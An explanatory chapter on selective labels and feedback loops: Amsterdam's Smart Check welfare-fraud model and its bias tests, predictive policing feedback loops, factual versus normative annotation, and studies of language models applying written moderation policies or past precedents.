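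## Welfare checks and policing: records made by where officials looked

Police who search only the people they find suspicious don't learn what they would have found on everyone else. Welfare departments leave the same gap in their records when they investigate only some applicants, so any model trained on those records faces the selective labels problem. In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would use past welfare investigations to pick out new applications worth investigating.

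The city had good reason to be careful. That same year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened to Smart Check, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which also published its methods. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' data, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results,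 so small differences in the figures below deserve little weight.

### What Smart Check learned from

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can request bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. One city document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

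The model had 15 inputs, including the value of an applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file, and whether the applicant had claimed benefits before. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists income and housing situation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background.

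Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the score, and then adds up the contributions. Staff can therefore see why an application scored as it did. Smart Check expressed the total as a number between 0 and 1 and flagged applications above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The positive label, "investigation-worthy", meant that city employees had found meaningful errors in the person's application. This label depends both on facts, such as whether the person had a hidden bank account, and on decisions, such as whether a missing document counts as a meaningful error. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had judged the same untidy paperwork more harshly when a migrant submitted it, the model would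 have learned that migrants made more errors.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city tried the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Neither nationality nor gender was an input, so these differences must have come through other inputs.

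Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

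The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often wrong. The measures can give different results because the share of people who warranted investigation differed between the two groups. The percentages imply that it was 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others.

When groups differ in this way, no model that wrongly flags anyone can treat them equally on all four measures, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure must always increase it on another.

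The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure was also easier to calculate, because the city only had to investigate the people the model had flagged. The third measure requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order, and for those the city relied on its caseworkers' judgement. But all four measures depend on the investigators' findings being correct, so none could reveal a prejudice present in both those findings and the training labels.

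The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their suspicions. Bias reversal, described in the section on bail, is one possible explanation. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, more of the Dutch applicants in the files would have done nothing wrong, and a model trained on those files would rate Dutch applicants as safer. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Amsterdam.

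### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used *reweighting*, which leaves every label unchanged but makes some cases count more in training. Cases that warranted investigation got a higher weight if the person had a Western nationality and a lower weight if not. For cases that did not warrant investigation, the weights were reversed.

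A standard formula for the weights is

weight = (cases in the group × cases with the label ÷ all cases) ÷ cases with both.

The numerator is the number of cases expected if the label were unrelated to the group. Suppose a city has 100 past investigations, 60 of Western nationals and 40 of others, and half of the 100 were investigation-worthy.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
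| Western, investigation-worthy | 24 | 1.25 | 30 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 36 | 0.83 | 30 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 26 | 0.77 | 20 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 14 | 1.43 | 20 |

Before reweighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases were investigation-worthy. After reweighting, the share was 50% in both groups. An input that was useful only as a clue to nationality no longer reduces the training error, so training no longer pushes the model to use it.

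The method treats the whole gap between 40% and 65% as a fault in the data. If investigators' prejudice produced the gap, reweighting removes the average effect of that prejudice. If some of the gap was real, the new model will overestimate the risk for Western applicants and underestimate it for the others. The training data alone can't show which is the case.

In Amsterdam, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, as intended. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap.

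Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had foreseen that weights that balance the totals for migrants could still leave too many wrongful flags for migrant women and too few for migrant men. A team could add weights for migrant women, but the same problem could then arise for migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and each smaller group has fewer cases for detecting a bias.

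### The 2023 pilot

Between April and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the bias was reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often in the past.

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the share of flagged applications that warranted investigation was barely different. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose that 7% of new applications really warranted investigation, and that they resembled the investigation-worthy cases in the training data. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds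 of 1.27 to 1 when half of all cases are positive. When only 7% are, the odds fall to

1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. A threshold that seemed to mean "more likely than not" would then mean about one chance in eleven. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found the new bias harder to explain.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes its research, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more convincing because it uses counts that the city supplied and anyone can inspect, whereas the city's summary gives no figures. A fair comparison with the old method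 was difficult. The Pulitzer Center article describes people reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on discrimination. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model.

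Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias in the algorithm. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

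### The arguments over Smart Check

In its Algorithm Register entry, the city argued that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. This claim came from tests before the pilot, and the register still included it in September 2025, under the status "out of use". The city also stressed that the model only gave advice. One enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and an employee from a different department would make the final decision. These checks protect people from an automatic refusal, but applicants could still be investigated needlessly if the first employee trusts the flag too much.

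A better argument for continuing the pilot is that the alternative was also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

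The critics did not think the caseworkers were fair either. Anke van der Vliet was a member of the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city. When asked about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always pointed it out. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also called treating age as a risk factor discriminatory. The city removed year of birth from the model before the pilot, but this did not address the council's objection to the project as a whole.

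De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify that risk. The pilot supports him on the second point, since using the model led to more investigations without noticeably raising the rate at which they found errors. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city's files would have been little help with that, because they covered only people who had applied.

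### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Police records have a similar gap, because officers can arrest people only for offences they find out about. A model that predicts arrests therefore predicts a combination of what people do and where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding had different numbers of speeding tickets.

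Their finding that extra inputs can make predictions worse was originally about this problem, though the section on hospital care applied it to medical costs. Suppose the police make an arrest for 20% of offences in a heavily policed district and 10% in a lightly policed one, and the average offender in each commits 10 offences a year. If one person in each district was arrested twice last year, the person in the heavily policed district probably committed about 10 offences and the person in the lightly policed district about 20.

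People's behaviour persists only in part, so suppose each person's offences next year will fall halfway between last year's figure and the average.

| | Estimated offences last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed district | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Lightly policed district | 20 | 15 | 1.5 |

A model given the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A court that used this prediction as a measure of future crime would rank the two people in the wrong order. A model without the district would give them the same score, which is less accurate for arrests but more accurate for offending.

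Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result about the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. In simplified notation,

change in error from adding an input = *V* − 2*C*.

Among people who are alike on all the other inputs, *V* is the variance that the new input adds to the predictions, and *C* is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. *V* can't be negative, so if *C* is zero or negative, as in the example, the new input makes the predictions worse. Even an input that moves the predictions in the right direction can make them worse, if it moves them so far that *C* is less than half of *V*. If arrests differed from offending only by random noise, *C* would equal *V*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more inputs would then help, as the usual advice assumes.

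They also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained two models on actual rearrests, one with age and number of past arrests, and the other with those inputs plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew which people had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it:

log-odds of reoffending = −1 − 0.01 × age + 0.5 × past arrests + *ρ* × heavily policed area,

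where the last input is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 elsewhere. When *ρ* was negative, meaning that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, the model without location predicted reoffending better. When *ρ* was sufficiently positive, the model with location did better. The simulation can't show which is true of the county. It shows that the choice depends on a number that arrest records don't contain, so designers have to estimate it from other evidence or test a range of plausible values.

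### How patrols shape the record

In the discussion so far, police have stayed in the same places while a model learned from their arrests. *Predictive policing* software uses past incidents to decide where officers go next, and what they find there becomes new data. One such product, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raised the predicted crime rate in its area. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) set out to explain why PredPol repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods in an earlier simulation of Oakland, California.

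Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Because of where officers went in the past, the police have recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Each day they send one patrol to a district chosen at random in proportion to its recorded incidents, so the first patrol has a 60% chance of going to North. A patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either district, and the police add any crime it discovers to that district's count.

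If the patrol discovers nothing, the record stays the same. If it discovers a crime, there is a 60% chance that North's count becomes 61 out of 101 and a 40% chance that it stays at 60 out of 101. North's expected share is then

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%.

The same holds for any starting numbers. If North has *n* of the *N* recorded incidents, its expected share after the next discovery is

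(*n*/*N*) × (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *n*/(*N* + 1) = *n*/*N*.

North's expected share of recorded discoveries therefore stays at 60% however long this continues, although the true share is 50%. After 900 more discoveries, the expected record is 600 to 400. With equal patrols in each district, it would be about 510 to 490. A police chief who compared the software's forecasts with new discoveries would find nothing wrong, because North would receive 60% of the patrols and produce about 60% of the discoveries.

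The actual share in any one city drifts up or down with luck in the early days before it settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about drawing coloured balls from an urn to show that the final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40 incidents, the share usually settles between 50% and 70%. With only 6 and 4, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so South could easily end up with most of the patrols.

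The loop does more damage when crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in North and an 11% chance in South. With patrols split equally, South produces 52% of the discoveries. Patrols then shift towards South, and once it receives 52% of them, it produces 54% of the discoveries. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run South gets all the patrols.

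A simulation of the urn model used estimates of drug use in two Oakland regions. Based on its share of drug use, the first region should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share of patrols approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Residents also report crimes themselves, and these reports reach the police wherever the patrols are. In the example with equal crime, any steady flow of reports in proportion to crime would eventually bring the record to 50%. When crime rates differ, reports reduce the distortion without removing it. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first Oakland region about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%, a modest error. The runaway effect is therefore mainly a danger for offences such as drug use, which the police usually have to discover themselves. But this calculation assumes that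 residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and considerable evidence indicates that they do not.

### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discoveries. Whenever a patrol discovers a crime, the police keep it in the data with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. At the start of the example they would keep 40% of the discoveries in North and 60% of those in South. The chance that a given day adds an incident to the data is then

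North: 0.6 × chance of discovery × 0.4 = 0.24 × chance of discovery,

South: 0.4 × chance of discovery × 0.6 = 0.24 × chance of discovery.

Both counts now grow at the same rate. Of the first 100 discoveries, about 60 are in North and 40 in South, and the police keep about 24 from each. The record moves from 60 and 40 to about 84 and 64, which lowers North's share to 57%, and that share continues towards 50%. If the chance of discovery is 10% in North and 11% in South, the police keep incidents in the ratio 10 to 11, so South ends up with 52% of the patrols instead of all of them.

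The police could avoid wasting data by keeping every discovery and dividing each district's count by the probability that a patrol would visit that district. In the example, 60 discoveries ÷ 0.6 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both come to 100. Li and colleagues used the same principle to estimate hiring yields. Reported incidents don't need this correction because they don't depend on where the patrols went.

A police force can apply the correction to the data it feeds into its software without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol in 300 simulated years of policing Oakland. Without the correction, the allocation of patrols varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right level. With it, the allocation stayed around the right level, though still noisy.

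The method adjusts for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers in North stop everyone they see and officers in South stop hardly anyone, they will still discover more crime in North even when the two districts have equal crime. The correction also requires patrols to visit every district sometimes, because it has no data from places they never go. Similarly, if the city had kept Smart Check and retrained it on the applications it flagged, it would have needed to investigate a small random sample of the other applications to find out what the model was missing. That would have meant investigating more people who had done nothing wrong.

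### Feedback without gaming

The residents of North and South behaved the same way throughout, and nobody tried to influence the software. The record stayed wrong because the system kept determining where officials looked. When people game a score, by contrast, they change their own behaviour, as with the charity letters in the grants office example. If welfare applicants did this, a model's predictions would get worse even if officials investigated applicants at random.

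Gaming and feedback loops can both make a measure less reliable with use, but they call for different remedies, and a remedy for one may make the other harder to solve. A paper from the 2025–26 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, warns that potential fraudsters could use published details of a risk profile to adapt their behaviour. It therefore allows government bodies to withhold an algorithm, or the indicators that are easiest to manipulate, if they can justify doing so. Such secrecy may discourage gaming, but it has no effect on a feedback loop, which operates the same way whether or not anyone outside the police knows the software exists. Secrecy also makes a loop harder for outsiders to find; the reporters could test Smart Check for bias only because Amsterdam had given them the model.

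## Content rules: learning from labelled decisions or reading the policy

The labels from Amsterdam's welfare investigations mixed facts with verdicts. Asking people only for facts and letting a program apply the rule could separate the two, but *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this makes the standard stricter. More cases are labelled as violations than when people apply the rule themselves, and models trained on the factual answers are harsher too.

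### Two groups of annotators

The researchers wrote four simple rules like those of schools, landlords and websites. An item broke the rule if it had any one of three features.

| Items | Features that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Photos of clothes | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Photos of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
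| Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 items for each rule and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to label them. For each item, 20 people answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision.

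The first group's answers produced more violations under all four rules, although in principle the two procedures should give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments, 37.8% of individual meals, and 63% of the meals that divided annotators most.

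The first group may have answered differently because they lacked context, since an outfit can seem revealing for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore told a third group what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school. That group's answers still differed from the verdicts of people who had read the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the verdicts of people who had read the rule as the correct answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing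 it with a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

### Why factual labels are harsher

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. A mistaken verdict may punish an innocent person, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. In *Study*, an MIT News article, Zewe quotes Balagopalan's caution that the team did not explicitly test this explanation.

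Simple decision theory shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that a skirt counts as short. Reporting a violation does less expected harm than staying silent if

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*),

where *W* is the harm of wrongly reporting a violation and *M* is the harm of missing one. If the two are equal, the threshold is one half. If a wrongful report is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds.

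Suppose that, of 20 annotators, 7 put the probability at 0.4, 6 at 0.6 and 7 at 0.8. Then 13 of them say the skirt is short under the lower threshold, but only 7 report a violation under the higher one. A majority vote would therefore flip from "violation" to "no violation", although every annotator's estimate stays the same. This also fits the finding that the gap is larger for items people disagree about.

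The experiment doesn't show that the lenient verdicts are right. A hospital kitchen checking meals for patients with diabetes might prefer the stricter standard. But most organisations that automate a rule want something close to the decisions their staff would make, so factual labels will mislead them.

The risk is greatest with records that someone kept for another purpose. A vet might write "large dog" in a file without deciding whether the dog's owner may keep their flat. If a landlord later buys the vet's files and adds the rule "no large dogs", the program will treat every borderline note as a breach. Past decisions have an advantage here because the people who made them knew the consequences, so their labels reflect any leniency they showed, though also their prejudices. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend a more expensive alternative, collecting new verdicts under conditions designed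 to limit bias. At the least, they want developers to disclose what they asked their annotators.

### Inferring a policy and reading one

Perspective API is a widely used tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Balagopalan and colleagues count it among the systems that apply factual labels to rules about conduct. Its provider is now retiring it. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), platforms are turning instead to language models that read a written policy.

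OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that staff have labelled under a policy, but not on the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the forbidden examples have in common and how they differ from the permitted ones. If the policy changes, staff must label examples again and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two language models that anyone can download. An operator gives the model a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the content before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating and use it the same day. OpenAI still used labelled decisions to develop this approach, training an internal tool called Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human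 experts. The model learned from the experts' decisions how to apply a policy it is given.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares several models that all read the policy. In the first test, each item came with several policies, and a model got credit only if its verdict was correct under every one. The other two columns give *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with *recall*, the share of violations that the model flags:

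F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

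The figures in the first column look poor partly because the test is strict. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score only 46%.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but gives no figures. Trained classifiers are also faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to pick out content for Safety Reasoner to review.

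Earlier research also favoured training. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) studied 150,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and found that small language models trained on such comments were on average 11.5% more accurate than much larger models given no examples. The larger models were those available in 2024, so the gap may since have narrowed.

Such training helps much less if the labels came from someone else's policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) tested Llama Guard on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Meta had trained this safety classifier on its own list of harms. It had an F1 of 0.14 on the Bluesky posts, and giving it Bluesky's policy raised this to 0.24. The general-purpose model from which Meta had built Llama Guard scored 0.44 with the same policy. The specialised training had apparently made the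 model worse at following a new policy.

General-purpose models did better when they were given a more detailed policy. Majumdar and colleagues first gave them only short definitions of Bluesky's labels, then added the principles behind the policy and detailed rules with exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it caught only 12% of the violations, though it flagged nothing wrongly.

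### Does the verdict follow the policy?

A model given a policy may still decide by its general sense of what is offensive. If that sense usually agrees with the policy, an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for it more directly by taking messages that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy. A model that follows the text should then call the message safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so 64% of the time, and a version that reasons at length did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built to enforce custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. Its accuracy also fell by 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reordered the rules.

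The three researchers then built their own model, LPG-4B, which has to name the rule that a message breaks. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that LPG-4B could reliably name the right clause even though its verdict barely depended on the clause's content. A moderator who saw the correct clause cited beside a verdict could easily assume that the model had applied it.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem through training. They wrote strict and permissive policies on subjects such as hate speech and harassment, then labelled the same content under each one. If a comment broke one policy but was acceptable under another, a model that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times and be wrong once. Some policies differed only by a single deleted category, such as one protected group.

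The resulting model is small by current standards, with 9 billion parameters. It scored an F1 of 91% on the team's hate speech test, against 87% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. On an outside test the two tied at 84%. The outside result is better evidence, because the team created the policies and labels for its own test by the same process as its training data. Two authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model. More importantly, the method requires policies so clear that people applying them independently almost always agree. The team's weakest result was 73% on harassment, although it could not tell whether the subject or the data was the cause.

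Wording and length can also affect a verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy changed some models' verdicts even when annotators had certified that the meaning was unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive model under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so a company would need to run this check on its own policy.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The models judged 500 scenarios, most of them exchanges between a user and an AI assistant, first against the whole list and then against each rule separately. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found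 a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

This leniency was general. For 65–79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly when the other rules were present, nearly always towards leniency. A model's verdict on the whole list also contradicted its separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. The rule-by-rule results are stronger evidence because they compare verdicts on the same rule, whereas part of the increase in contradictions may occur because more checks give more chances for error. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false report in 44% of scenarios. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against, so they could not tell which verdicts were right.

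### Deciding from past decisions

Written rules also leave things out. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared them with a community's past decisions, used roughly as courts use precedents. For each new case, a program retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then marked which were relevant. The final decision was the most common one among the relevant cases, and the most similar case settled any tie.

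In the comparison condition, people and the model read written guidelines and decided for themselves. Chen and Zhang tried both methods with five groups. Three were Reddit communities, for which they recruited 35 regular users to decide whether to keep or remove comments. For the other two, 60 online workers rated how toxic posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy advantage of past decisions over written guidelines, in percentage points.

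| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole, about personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but the samples were small. People judged only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus, 20 from r/Games and 30 from r/AmItheAsshole.

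For the Reddit comments, the study counted an answer as correct if it matched what the moderators had done, so "accuracy" here means the rate of agreement with them. Past decisions by the same moderators are naturally a good guide to their other decisions, even unfair ones.

Chen and Zhang also asked people for their own decision after they had read the past cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the written rules, so the gain apparently came from making the precedents binding rather than just showing them. On r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerated ambiguous comments, which may have left less for precedents to clarify.

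### When examples add something to the rules

Majumdar and colleagues made a similar comparison on Bluesky and found almost no difference. Instead of the detailed policy, they gave models ten typical posts for each label that Bluesky's moderation service had applied, along with ten safe posts. The table shows F1 on the random posts and on a second set of 1,000 posts that resembled moderated posts but had not been moderated.

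| Model | Random posts: policy | Random posts: examples | Similar posts: policy | Similar posts: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Only about 27 of the random posts were violations, so one more false alarm could account for Gemini's drop from 0.60 to 0.59. Using examples cost about three times as much with Gemini and made Gemma more than six times slower.

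The two studies' results probably differ for several reasons. The models in the Bluesky study were newer and may read policies better. Its policy was also unusually complete, with 177 rules and a list of exceptions, and examples add less when the policy already gives the details. Chen and Zhang instead used the guidelines that Reddit communities publish for their members.

The studies also defined correct answers differently. In the Bluesky study, the researchers labelled every post themselves using the platform's published categories, and those labels counted as correct. The examples came from Bluesky's moderation service, and the researchers judged about 16% of the posts it had flagged acceptable. This gave the written policy an advantage, just as the Reddit study's definition favoured precedents. An organisation comparing the two methods therefore first has to decide whether its past decisions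 or its written policy is closer to its intended standard.

The choice of examples matters too. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the typical examples with the moderated posts most similar to the new one, the models flagged far too many posts. This may be because nearly all the examples were violations and the few safe ones came from organisations such as news outlets and universities, so the models had no similar safe examples when a post looked rude but was harmless. Chen and Zhang's program retrieved both kept and removed comments, which can show what separates the two.

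Suppose a forum's only rule is "be civil". Its moderators have removed 18 of 20 comments that called another member an idiot, and kept 18 of 20 that called a politician an idiot. The rule doesn't settle whether to remove a new comment insulting a senator, but the precedents clearly favour keeping it, and a majority vote cancels out the two odd decisions. Examples can also show how strict a standard is. A guideline can define toxicity without making clear what deserves a 3 rather than a 4, but 15 rated posts may make the difference obvious.

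Learning from past decisions requires that the forum has similar cases, that its moderators were fairly consistent, and that the standard has not changed since. The record must also include the facts that decided each case. Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a hard case, because the same words can express pride or contempt depending on who writes them. Chance and Chang tested eight language models on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. No model reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Past decisions might work better than definitions, but if the record contains only the text of each post, identical posts could have opposite decisions with nothing to explain the difference.

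Examples can also pass on habits that nobody would put in a rule. Chance and Chang cite research showing that hate speech classifiers associate African American English with toxicity. If the forum's moderators had made the same association, the precedents would carry it into new decisions.

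## Language models shown past cases beside a written policy

Refund desks, warranty services and insurers usually have more detailed rules than a forum, but some requests still aren't clearly covered. They can now give a language model the policy, the new request and a few similar past cases with the staff's decisions, and the model approves or denies the request. Nobody trains the model on the past cases, so a change to the policy takes effect at the next decision. But the model reads the policy and the past cases together, so it may still follow the past decisions instead of the policy.

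*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a working system of this kind on a large e-commerce platform. Sellers can appeal when the platform restricts them. One reviewer screens the appeals, and another re-examines those the first rejected. The system stores each past appeal as a chain linking evidence, checks, conclusions and the decision. For a new appeal, it fetches similar chains and works out which checks are missing. If it can't decide without them, it asks for more information.

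A language model without these aids agreed with the second reviewers on 70.8% of test appeals. Modelling the checks and allowing requests for information raised this to 87.5%, and adding the past cases raised it to 95.8%. In production the rate was 96.3%.

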